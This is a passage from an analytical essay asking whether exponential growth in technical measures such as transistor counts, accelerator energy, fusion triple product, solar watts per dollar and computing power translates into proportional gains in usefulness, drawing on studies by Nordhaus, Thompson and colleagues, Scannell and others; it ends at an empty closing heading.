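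Even so, the official figure of 6 percent looks much too small. If performance grew 29 percent a year, the price of a given amount of performance would have fallen about 22 percent a year even with constant launch prices. It is harder to say whether the decline slowed after 2004, because the answer depends on how one measures chip quality.

Sawyer and So (2018) explain in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* that the debate influenced BLS's own work. Adams and Sawyer (2024) confirm in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* that microprocessor prices now change mainly when new models replace old ones, which makes quality adjustment crucial. BLS has since adopted a hedonic model for desktop processors that includes a performance benchmark, with plans to re-estimate it every quarter. The method doesn't necessarily show prices falling rapidly, and one published estimate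 was a 0.71 percent increase.

### A thousandfold in ten years

Performance claims for AI chips seem to show that computing is speeding up again. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are good at multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, the largest designer of GPUs, has claimed that single-chip performance on AI tasks rose about a thousandfold in a decade, doubling about every year. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the gain in a talk at the 2023 Hot Chips conference.

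| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.0 |

The largest factor comes from less precise arithmetic. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 bits makes room for about 16 times as many multiplications. AI systems usually still work well at the lower precision, but a weather model or an engineering simulation may not.

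More complex instructions also save energy. A processor has to fetch and interpret every instruction, which can take more energy than the arithmetic itself. If one instruction multiplies two small grids of numbers instead of a single pair, the processor spreads that overhead across many calculations. Some processors can also skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. This doubles the speed only if an AI system's developers can set half of the relevant numbers to zero without making the system much worse.

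Moore's law in the narrow sense explains only part of the manufacturing factor. A 2.5-fold gain in ten years means doubling every 7.6 years. Soft Machines likewise attributes much of the improvement in Nvidia's H100 chip to number formats and arithmetic, and only a fraction to Moore's law.

Removing the gains from number formats and sparsity leaves a 31-fold improvement, or a doubling every two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, independently estimated a similar rate in 2023. It found that GPU performance on 32-bit numbers doubled about every 2.3 years, a 20-fold gain in a decade. For GPUs used in machine learning, performance per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years, a 27-fold gain in a decade.

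The thousandfold figure is fair for a company whose AI system works just as well with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. But it is a poor basis for extrapolation, because four of the ten doublings came from shortening numbers. They were halved twice, from 32 bits to 8, and can be halved only three more times before each number is a single bit.

### Whether Moore's law is dead

According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead in September 2022, while Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, disagreed. Brooks also considers it over, but specifically for what manufacturers put on silicon wafers. Each position is defensible for some of the metrics associated with Moore's law.

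| Metric | Record |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2021 |
| Transistors per unit area | Doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002; much slower since about 2020 |
| Manufacturing cost per transistor | Fell by 20 to 30 percent a year for decades; slower since the 2010s |
| Clock speed | Doubled every 2.2 years from 1981 to 2000; almost flat since |
| Desktop processor performance | Doubled every 18 months in the 1990s and every 2.7 years from 2004 to 2013 |
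| Computations per joule | Doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards |
| GPU performance at fixed precision | Doubled about every two years in the decade to the early 2020s |
| GPU performance in the fastest available format | Doubled about every year over the same decade |

"Moore's law is dead" is therefore most accurate when it refers to shrinking transistors and the savings that shrinking brought. People who say the law continues usually mean that the number of transistors per chip or computing power is still growing. Manufacturers can add transistors without shrinking them by making larger chips or by mounting several pieces of silicon in one package, as they do for the H100. But they then have to pay for more silicon, whereas they used to fit twice as many transistors in the same area every two years.

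Even density may start to rise faster again without further shrinking. The industry's 2023 roadmap, which Soft Machines summarises, includes a design for 2031 that stacks one transistor on top of another, roughly doubling the number per unit area. The roadmap includes no further shrinking after that, and density would grow only as manufacturers add more layers.

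## Which measures make other technologies look exponential?

Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, thinks Moore's law has given people unrealistic expectations of progress in other fields. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Moore's Curse*, he calculated how fast some of the things modern life depends on have improved.

| Quantity | Period | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
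|---|---|---|---|
| American corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbine generators | 1900–2000 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 41 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 years |

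Smil's rates are values of k, the growth rate in the exponential formula. He put k for chips at 46 percent a year and concluded that progress outside microchips is an order of magnitude slower.

Smil's growth rates depend on which vehicles and years he compared. He left SUVs and pickups out of his fuel economy figure, while the EPA's average for all new vehicles grew by only 1.5 percent a year. His figure for travel speed compares an ocean liner of 1900 with the Boeing 707 of 1958. Airliners have hardly become faster since, so measuring from 1900 to 2014 would give growth of about 2.9 percent a year, which is too low for the years before 1958 and too high for the years after.

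Lighting looks slow because Smil measured light per watt, which is limited because a lamp can't turn more than all of its electricity into light. By contrast, Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, cites Haitz's law for light-emitting diodes (LEDs), under which the light from a single LED package rises 20-fold every decade and the cost of a given amount of light falls tenfold. Light per package therefore grows by 35 percent a year and light per dollar by 26 percent. Manufacturers can raise light per package by making a package that uses more power, but light per dollar matters to anyone buying a lamp. Smil would not see this trend as a counterexample, because he counted LEDs and solar cells among the products that had benefited from progress in chips.

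### Bombs

The explosive yield of the largest bombs grew faster than transistor counts for a time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as 15 kilotons of TNT and that of the Soviet Tsar Bomba, tested in 1961, as 50 megatons. The largest yield therefore rose 3,300-fold in 16 years, doubling every 16 months on average.

Then the growth stopped, because armed forces had little use for bombs that large. The most powerful warhead the United States still deployed in 2021 had a yield of 1.2 megatons, less than a fortieth of the Tsar Bomba's.

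On other measures, nuclear weapons produced a sudden jump or no clear progress. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4,400 kilograms, according to the blog post *kilotons per kilogram* (2013). At that weight, it was about 3,400 times as powerful as an equal weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the first nuclear weapons with chemical explosives, which had improved slowly since gunpowder. At that rate, the same gain in explosive power per kilogram would have taken about 7,000 years.

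But explosive power per dollar showed no such jump. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. A bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including a share of its development cost. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because it leaves out the cost of turning the explosive into a bomb. Nuclear explosives later became much cheaper. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 a ton, if each weapon has a yield of 50 kilotons.

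### Particle accelerators

The Livingston chart, named after the accelerator builder M. Stanley Livingston, plots the highest energy that particle accelerators had reached at each date. Shiltsev, who worked at the American accelerator laboratory Fermilab, found that this energy grew exponentially between 1930 and 1990, by a factor of e every 5.2 years. This is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 years, and the energy grew about 100,000-fold over the whole period. Each new technique typically reached two to seven times the energy of the one before.

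Converting a collider's energy into the energy that a single beam would need to produce the same collisions in a fixed target can make the chart look much steeper. Physicists often do this to put colliders and fixed-target machines on one chart. In a fixed-target machine, a beam hits stationary matter, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so all of their energy is available for creating new particles.

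The conversion follows from special relativity. Let E be the energy of a particle in the beam, m the mass of the particles in both beam and target, and E_cm the energy available in the collision. When E is much larger than mc²,

E_cm² ≈ 2mc² × E

and therefore

E ≈ E_cm² / (2mc²)

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva has collided protons with 6.8 teraelectronvolts (TeV) in each beam, so E_cm is 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). For a proton, mc² is 0.938 GeV. The equivalent beam energy is then

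13,600² / (2 × 0.938) ≈ 99 million GeV

or about 99,000 TeV, which is 14,500 times the energy of the actual beams.

The formula squares E_cm, which doubles the growth rate. If collider energy doubles every 3.6 years, the equivalent beam energy doubles every 1.8 years, slightly faster than transistors per chip. The line also jumps where the chart switches from fixed-target machines to colliders. A fixed-target machine with a 400 GeV beam appears at 400 GeV, but a collider with two such beams appears at 340,000 GeV.

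The converted figure is useful for comparing a collider with cosmic rays, which hit particles in the atmosphere that are almost at rest. But creating a particle twice as heavy takes twice the collision energy, E_cm, so E_cm is the better measure for a physicist looking for new particles. In the older fixed-target machines, collision energy grew with the square root of beam energy, so its exponential growth rate was only half that of beam energy.

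Neither version of the chart stayed on trend. Fermilab's Tevatron was the world's most powerful accelerator for about 25 years, until the LHC overtook it around 2010. A doubling every 3.6 years would have raised the record about 120-fold in that time. Even after later upgrades, the LHC's collisions have only about seven times the energy of the Tevatron's.

While the Tevatron's energy stayed almost constant, physicists made it more useful by raising its luminosity, which measures how many collisions it can produce. They need many collisions because the events they look for are rare. About 30 separate improvements, averaging 14 percent each, raised the luminosity 50-fold between 2001 and 2011. It doubled about every 17 months from 2002 to 2007, and about every six years after that.

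### Fusion

A fusion power plant would heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse and release energy. In 1955, the British engineer John Lawson worked out what such a plant would need. The ratio of the energy released to the energy used for heating depends on the fuel's temperature and on its density multiplied by a time. In machines that hold the fuel with magnetic fields, that time is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the fuel would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. Multiplying temperature, density and this confinement time gives the fusion triple product.

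*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the results of dozens of experiments. The table shows four of the records set by tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that have come closest to producing net energy by magnetic confinement. One kiloelectronvolt (keV) corresponds to about 12 million degrees Celsius.

| Machine | Year | Temperature (keV) | Density (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (T-3 = 1) |
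|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 1 |
| PLT | 1976 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.04 | 160 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.052 | 6,000 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 | 0.28 | 39,000 |

From 1969 to 1995 the triple product doubled every 20 months on average. Shiltsev's fit for 1969 to 1999 also gives 20 months, compared with 22 months for transistors per chip.

Much of this speed comes from multiplying three quantities. Between T-3 and TFTR, temperature doubled every 3.6 years, confinement time every four years, and density only about every 17 years. Multiplying them is better justified than dividing a computer's performance by everything that happens to be falling, because density and confinement time can make up for each other. But Wurzel and Hsu emphasise that temperature can't be traded against the other two. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product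 that would be enough for a tokamak to break even at about 20 keV, but its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, so it was still far from breaking even. TFTR still has the tokamak record for the triple product, but JET, a European machine, released more energy relative to its heating in 1997 with a lower triple product.

No tokamak has exceeded TFTR's triple product since 1995. At the earlier pace, the record would have doubled another 18 times by 2026. JET's last experiments, in 2023, reached less than a fifth of TFTR's value, although they were designed for other purposes. They set a record for the fusion energy released in a single experiment, 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours). ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, should reach about nine times TFTR's triple product in 2039. If it does, the doubling time since 1995 will have been about 14 years.

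The ITER project's own page, *FUSION ENERGY*, describes fusion research as less than a factor of ten away from the performance a power plant needs. Before 1995, a tenfold improvement took less than six years.

At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, where lasers compress a small pellet of fuel, the triple product stopped being useful because it fell in the best experiments. A pellet that burns better blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time in the formula. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series in 2021 and plot its energy gain instead. Energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. NIF's gain reached 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025.

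A fusion experiment can have a gain above 1 even when the facility uses more energy than it produces. In the 2022 experiment, 2.05 megajoules of laser energy released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but powering the lasers took 300 megajoules, according to Slashdot's *Since 2022 Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough* (2025). *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) estimated that a practical power plant would probably need a gain of at least 20 with magnetic machines and 100 with lasers. It also considered cost and public acceptance as important as energy gain. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with a lower triple product than tokamaks because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

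There was still no fusion power plant in October 2026, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). That month, the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" after heating its plasma past 1 keV. This may be a real advance for its type of machine, but TFTR's plasma was about 40 times as hot in 1995. According to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), NIF was still the only machine to have achieved a gain above 1. CFS, which published the article, expects its SPARC tokamak to be next.

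Banks (2026) reports in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70 percent of fusion companies expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. But Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion, one of the most valuable of these companies, was hedging on when it would first sell electricity. Measured in kilowatt-hours supplied to customers, fusion has made no progress since 1969. The triple product can still be a good measure of the physics, but nobody could have used its slope to predict the date of the first power plant.

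### Solar panels

Solar cells have little room for growth in efficiency, the share of sunlight they turn into electricity. Commercial panels already convert more than 20 percent, and an ordinary silicon cell can't convert much more than 30. But Naam's *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?* reports that the number of watts a dollar buys grew by 14 percent a year over 37 years, or about 130-fold. It gives the doubling time as about four years, but at 14 percent a year, doubling takes a little over five.

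Kevin Kelly, whose Technium essay discusses Moore's early charts, wrote in 2009 that solar prices had fallen for two decades, "but not exponentially". Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster* describes an exponential drop over 30 years. The disagreement may come partly from Kelly's shorter period. Naam's first estimate, which he later updated, was growth of only 7.5 percent a year. Over twenty years, that rate gives only a fourfold improvement, too little to tell an exponential from a straight line with much confidence. Kelly also seems to have been looking for growth as fast as that of chips, since he asked why solar cells did not "double in efficiency and halve in cost every two years". Efficiency could not have kept doubling, because a cell that started at 15 percent would pass 100 percent at the third doubling.

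The price could fall so far without the panel itself being transformed. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that clean energy devices look much the same decade after decade, and that solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers scaled up production and gained experience. Efficiency and price can therefore both be valid measures of progress in solar power. A company building a solar farm on cheap desert land cares mostly about price, while the owner of a small roof may pay extra for efficiency.

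### Reading DNA

The biophysicist Rob Carlson has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing, the process of reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in a DNA molecule. The cost per base fell steadily on a logarithmic axis. When Carlson first published his curves, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that sequencing costs were falling exponentially.

A DNA base is as convenient a unit as a bit because it is easy to count and is the same unit whichever machine reads it. Kelly wondered whether the cost of sequencing was falling just because computers were getting cheaper, but Carlson attributed most of the drop to new methods, cheaper chemicals and reading many pieces of DNA at once.

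But the cost per base leaves out data processing, which Carlson told Kelly cost at least as much as reading the DNA. If he was right, free sequencing would have saved a hospital at most half the cost of learning what a patient's genes meant, while a laboratory that needed only the raw sequence would have received the full benefit.

### Storing energy

Whether energy storage looks exponential depends on which devices the chart includes. Koh and Magee found that the energy stored per kilogram grew by 2.8 percent a year for batteries, 11.1 percent for flywheels and 14.8 percent for capacitors.

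But capacitors were still about a hundredfold behind the best batteries in 2005, so their faster growth didn't matter to someone choosing a power source for a car that year. If both kept improving at their past rates, capacitors would need about 40 more years to catch up on energy per kilogram. They would need about 30 on energy per litre, where they grew by 21.5 percent a year against 3.7 percent for batteries.

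Koh and Magee mention in a footnote that a tank of fuel stores energy far better than any of these devices. A chart of the best available energy storage that included gasoline would therefore have stayed flat while batteries improved. They had a reason to leave fuel out, since a tank has to be refilled rather than recharged, but a driver who wants range would still compare the two.

### Flying faster or more safely

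Measured by speed, air travel has barely improved in nearly seventy years. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew more than twice as fast between 1976 and 2003, but few people could afford it.

Air travel looks quite different when measured by safety. The number of passengers who die for every million who board has roughly halved each decade since the late 1960s. This means the number of flights a person could take for each expected death has grown by about 7 percent a year. That is still slow compared with chips, but it is faster than anything in Smil's table, and it happened during the period when his measure of air travel stopped improving.

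Passengers would like flights to be both faster and safer, but most would not accept the risks of flying in 1970 to cut an eight-hour flight to seven.

### Kelly's list

Kelly collected as many examples of exponential progress as he could find. He looked for ratios, such as light per dollar, and left out totals, such as kilometres travelled, because totals rise with population. All the technologies on his list doubled their performance every 8 to 30 months.

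Kelly thought this narrow range needed an explanation. Mark Kryder, an engineer at the disk manufacturer Seagate, suggested that companies take one or two years to bring out a new product and that engineers can usually double performance in that time. This may be true of disk drives, but Kelly's choice of examples could produce a narrow range by itself. A doubling time of 30 months means growth of 32 percent a year. Slower exponentials are harder to notice, and Kelly had already dismissed solar panels. When Magee and colleagues studied 28 technologies without requiring fast growth, they found rates equivalent to doubling times of 17 months to 23 years. Kelly's own essay includes a slower case, communication costs in the United States, which halved every 79 months before deregulation in about 1993 and every 12 months once optical fibre was in place.

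The list also can't show how common exponential growth is, because Kelly included only measures that grew exponentially. He did name some that didn't, including the top speed of electric motors, the hardness of steel and the yield of sulphuric acid from its raw materials. But yield can't exceed 100%, so it could not have kept growing exponentially.

Kelly claimed that exponential progress occurs in technologies that get smaller. His examples all involve small things such as electrons, bits, pixels and genes, and he saw no exponential progress in skyscrapers, space stations or aircraft. He argued that larger things need more energy than smaller ones, and energy is scarce.

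Accelerators are a clear counterexample to the broad version of this claim. Their energy grew exponentially for sixty years while they grew from benchtop devices to the LHC's 27-kilometre ring. The triple product also rose fast as tokamaks became larger, and so did the powered distance of electric lines as utilities built bigger lines.

Kelly could reply that none of these is the ratio of performance to cost he asked for. This is a good reply for power lines, which improved much more slowly per dollar. Accelerators and tokamaks also ran into the problem he describes, since each new record needed a larger and more expensive machine, and the intervals between records grew to decades. Solar panels are harder for him to explain, because watts per dollar is such a ratio, and it grew exponentially as factories got bigger and the panels stayed roughly the same.

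A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Shrinking a component can make it cheaper, faster and more efficient at once, so technologies that shrink have had the fastest and longest growth in performance per dollar. Technologies that get bigger can also improve exponentially, but often only while someone is willing to pay for a larger version.

### Would anyone want the quantity if its line were flat?

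People chart some measures because they want more of the quantity, and others because the quantity happens to rise. A simple test is whether anyone would still record the measure if it had stopped improving. Solar companies would have quoted the price per watt even if it had stayed constant, and airlines and regulators would have counted deaths. It is harder to imagine anyone measuring military progress after 1961 by the yield of the largest bomb.

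Some measures are useful even though they don't describe anything a customer wants. The triple product is one example. Lawson's analysis showed how temperature, density and time affect energy gain before physicists had a rising trend to plot. A collider's equivalent beam energy is also useful for comparison with cosmic rays. It is a poor choice only when someone uses its slope to show how fast accelerators improve.

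Buyers can also stop caring about a measure while it is still rising. Early digital cameras took coarse pictures, so buyers cared about the number of pixels, and manufacturers increased it exponentially. After about a decade, Kelly writes, the resolution was good enough and buyers began to care about speed and performance in low light. He considers it normal for people to master one thing and move on to the next, and he expects a new curve to begin each time. That is reasonable for cameras, because photographers did want better pictures in the dark. But a chart-maker who looks for a new rising line whenever an old one flattens will nearly always find one, whether or not users want what it measures.

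## Does exponential growth in a technical measure make a technology equally more useful?

The computing power used for American weather forecasts grew by about 51 percent a year between 1956 and 2017 (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). But the forecasts improved slowly. The average error in temperatures predicted three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or about 0.06 degrees a year.

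Computing power is an input to a weather forecast, and the size of the forecast's error measures its performance. Its value to the user is a third quantity. A farmer who wants to harvest before the first frost gains nothing from a more accurate forecast on a warm night, but may save a crop with one when the temperature is close to freezing. Moore's law describes an input, so we can't infer from its slope how fast performance or value has grown.

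### Claasen's law

In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed a simple rule for converting technology into usefulness:

usefulness = log(technology)

Under this rule, each doubling of the technical measure adds the same amount of usefulness. If the measure doubles every two years, usefulness therefore grows linearly.

The usual example is computer memory. If usefulness is the base-2 logarithm of memory in megabytes, 128 megabytes has a usefulness of 7, because 2⁷ is 128. Doubling the memory to 256 megabytes raises its usefulness to 8, an improvement of one seventh. Doubling the usefulness to 14 would take 16,384 megabytes, 128 times the original memory.

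The "one seventh" and the "twice" depend on the unit, because the logarithm puts usefulness on an interval scale. In kilobytes, the same 128 megabytes is 2¹⁷, so its usefulness is 17 and doubling the memory adds only one seventeenth. Under the law, each doubling adds as much usefulness as the one before, whatever the unit.

If that is right, usefulness can grow exponentially only if the technology grows much faster than exponentially. Starting from 128 megabytes, the first doubling of usefulness requires multiplying memory by 128, and the second requires multiplying it by a further 16,384. The blog post *Classen's law* (2009), which misspells the name, gives this as a reason to doubt a technological singularity, a point at which progress accelerates out of control.

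Claasen's law began as an intuition. Elektor's *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?* argues for the same rule on the grounds that people have absorbed progress in computing calmly. A horse cart covers 30 kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour and a supersonic aircraft in a minute. That roughly thousandfold improvement took centuries and transformed society, while information technology improved by as much in ten to fifteen years without leaving people bewildered. But the calm may instead show that people adapt quickly to large benefits. In *High speed*, Claasen (1999) described computational power as "mainly an intuitive notion" and asked what the average consumer would gain from endless increases in it. Answering that question requires data on what people did with the extra power.

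### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson and colleagues collected such data for five fields. Their chess records run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer world championship, and their records for the board game Go start in 1990. The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). For protein folding, they used a regular contest in which teams predict proteins' three-dimensional shapes. For oil, they used the success rate of the oil company BP's exploratory offshore wells.

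In each field they fitted the equation

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
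| Protein folding | Match with the real shape (0 to 100) | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Performance here follows the pattern Claasen described for usefulness. Doubling the computing power adds about 73 points to a chess program's rating and reduces the error in a three-day forecast by a tenth of a degree.

In a game where each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. Each further move requires ten times as much computation, so the depth of the search grows with the logarithm of computing power. In weather models, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions requires about eight times as much computation, so resolution grows with the cube root of computing power, which is slow but faster than logarithmic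 growth.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a constant factor. These fitted about as well as the logarithmic curves, so the data do not show which kind is right. For three-day forecasts, the power law explained 92 percent of the variation, and each tenfold increase cut the error by about 8 percent. The power law is more believable over the long run, because the logarithmic curve would reach perfect forecasts after nine more tenfold increases. With either curve, doubling the computing power improves the forecast very little.

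Whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the rating system, and Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies that ratio by four. Chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which is linear, but their expected ratio of points against a fixed opponent doubled about every three years. The ratio stops mattering once the program wins nearly every game. At 400 points ahead, it takes 91 percent of the points, so further progress can add at most 9 percentage points.

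### How much credit computing deserves

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. The percentages measure how closely performance followed computing power, not how much performance would have improved if only the hardware had changed. Programmers also wrote better software over the same decades, and a regression on two rising series attributes to computing power the effects of anything else that rose alongside it.

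Thompson and colleagues also use evidence from outside their regressions to argue that computing power caused the progress. NOAA tests whether more computing would help by letting a calculation run for longer than it could in normal use, and uses the results to justify buying new machines. The owners of these systems also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which they probably would not have done if the extra power had been useless. This is convincing evidence that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for nine tenths of the progress. One of the studies they cite found that a recent chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue reached that level a few years later by examining 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues accept that their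 figures implicitly include the software changes needed to use the extra power.

Two of the five results also rest on little data. For protein folding, the researchers reviewed about 200 papers and found only five that reported enough to calculate the computing power used. For oil, they had planned to study four companies, but two had too little data, and they distrusted the records of a third because its success rate often jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next.

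The estimate for BP can't be taken literally either. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that growth would have raised its drilling success rate by 228 points, which is impossible. The regression offsets this with an estimated decline of 14 points a year, or 294 points in total, as companies used up the easy sites. When two effects this large nearly cancel and both grow steadily over time, small errors in the data can greatly change the estimate of either one.

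### The price of light

Thompson and colleagues found that performance grew much more slowly than the input. Nordhaus's history of lighting shows that an index based on inputs can also miss most of the progress in performance.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, chose lighting because the service has stayed the same since ancient Babylon while the devices that provide it have changed completely. He measured light in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of visible light, and a traditional 60-watt bulb gives off about 860 lumens.

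He first worked out how much light each device produced from its fuel, and for the oldest devices he measured this himself. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood in front of a light meter, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* lists the efficiencies he calculated.

| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
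| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle (made from whale wax) | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |

Nordhaus combined these efficiencies with the price of each fuel to get the price of a lumen-hour. He then compared it with a conventional index, which tracks the prices of what people buy to make light. The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016) reports that the conventional index rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992. The price of light itself fell to about one three-hundredth of its 1800 level, according to Bresnahan and Gordon's *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996). Nordhaus concluded that the conventional method overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

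The gap is only about 3.6 percent a year, which is easy to overlook in any one year. It arises for the same reason that the official index of chip prices missed new processors. An index that follows the price of candles, and later the price of electricity, does not capture that households got far more light for their money when they switched.

The change is just as large when measured in working time. AIER, an American economics institute, reports, based on Nordhaus's figures, that gathering enough wood for 1,000 lumen-hours of light would have taken about 60 hours. Workers in the early nineteenth century could earn enough to buy that much light in about six hours.

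Nordhaus then asked what would follow if official statistics missed progress in other goods too. Officially, American real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Assuming different amounts of error for different kinds of goods, he estimated that the true increase was between 40-fold and 190-fold.

The economist Charles Hulten worked backwards from these estimates. Americans had an average disposable income of about $17,200 in 1991, so a 13-fold rise since 1800 implies an income of about $1,300 in 1800, in 1991 money. Nordhaus's low estimate of the rise implies $430 and his high estimate implies $90, and it is hard to believe anyone could have lived on $90 a year. Bresnahan and Gordon think diminishing returns are part of the explanation. A family gains more from the first lamp in a dark house, which lets them read in the evening, than from the twentieth, which lights an empty corridor.

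A simple model shows how a huge fall in price can have a much smaller value. Suppose that someone always spends £100 a year on light, and so buys twice as much whenever the price halves. Economists measure the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have been willing to pay and the amount the buyer did pay. If the price falls from p₀ to p₁, the yearly surplus grows by

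£100 × ln(p₀ / p₁)

Each halving is worth £69 a year, however many halvings came before it. This is Claasen's law again, but derived from how people spend their money, which also gives the value of each halving.

British data suggest that constant spending is a rough but reasonable assumption. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* found that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending per person therefore little more than doubled, while income per person rose 15-fold. In the model, a 3,000-fold fall in price is worth about £800 a year to someone who spends £100 a year on light. That is a large benefit, but light has not become 3,000 times as valuable to its users.

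The model has its own limits, since it assumes constant tastes over two centuries and counts only light. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that electric lighting also saved people the time they had spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps.

### Eroom's law

In drug research, the tools improved exponentially while results per dollar got worse. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, named this decline Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950. Over sixty years, it fell a hundredfold after inflation. By 2010 the industry was spending an average of $2.17 billion on research for each new drug, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating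 change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

Meanwhile, Scannell writes in an essay for the OECD that laboratory tools became more efficient at rates like those of computer chips, and that DNA sequencing improved even faster. If drug companies had depended mainly on these tools, new drugs should have become cheaper.

The tools may speed up steps that were not holding research back. That could explain why better tools helped little, but not why the cost of a drug rose a hundredfold, so something else must have become harder. Scannell and colleagues point out that a new drug has to improve on the drugs doctors already have, so each success raises the standard for the next. Regulators have also become stricter. If the easy oil had gone, BP's geologists faced a similar problem, because they would have needed better models each year just to find as much as before.

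Scannell and colleagues also suspect that the industry adopted the wrong methods. Companies moved towards testing large numbers of molecules against a single biological target, often without knowing enough about the disease to tell whether acting on that target would help patients. Scannell's later work concentrates on this problem, and the US National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell* describes his focus as predictive validity, or how well results in a laboratory model of a disease predict results in people.

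Predictive validity can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose that the true quality of molecules follows a bell curve, that laboratory scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and that a company develops the molecule with the best score. If it tests 100 molecules, its choice will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical molecule. If it tests 1,000, its choice will be 1.62 standard deviations better. The company could get the same improvement with 100 molecules by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.65. A tool that makes tests ten times cheaper therefore helps no more than a moderately better model of the disease, and it does harm if it leads researchers to use a worse model.

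The decline did not continue after 2010. Scannell and other colleagues found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that approvals per dollar had started to rise again. The number of approvals is only a rough measure of value, though, because a drug that cures a common disease counts the same as one that barely improves on its predecessor.

### When a doubling is worth a doubling

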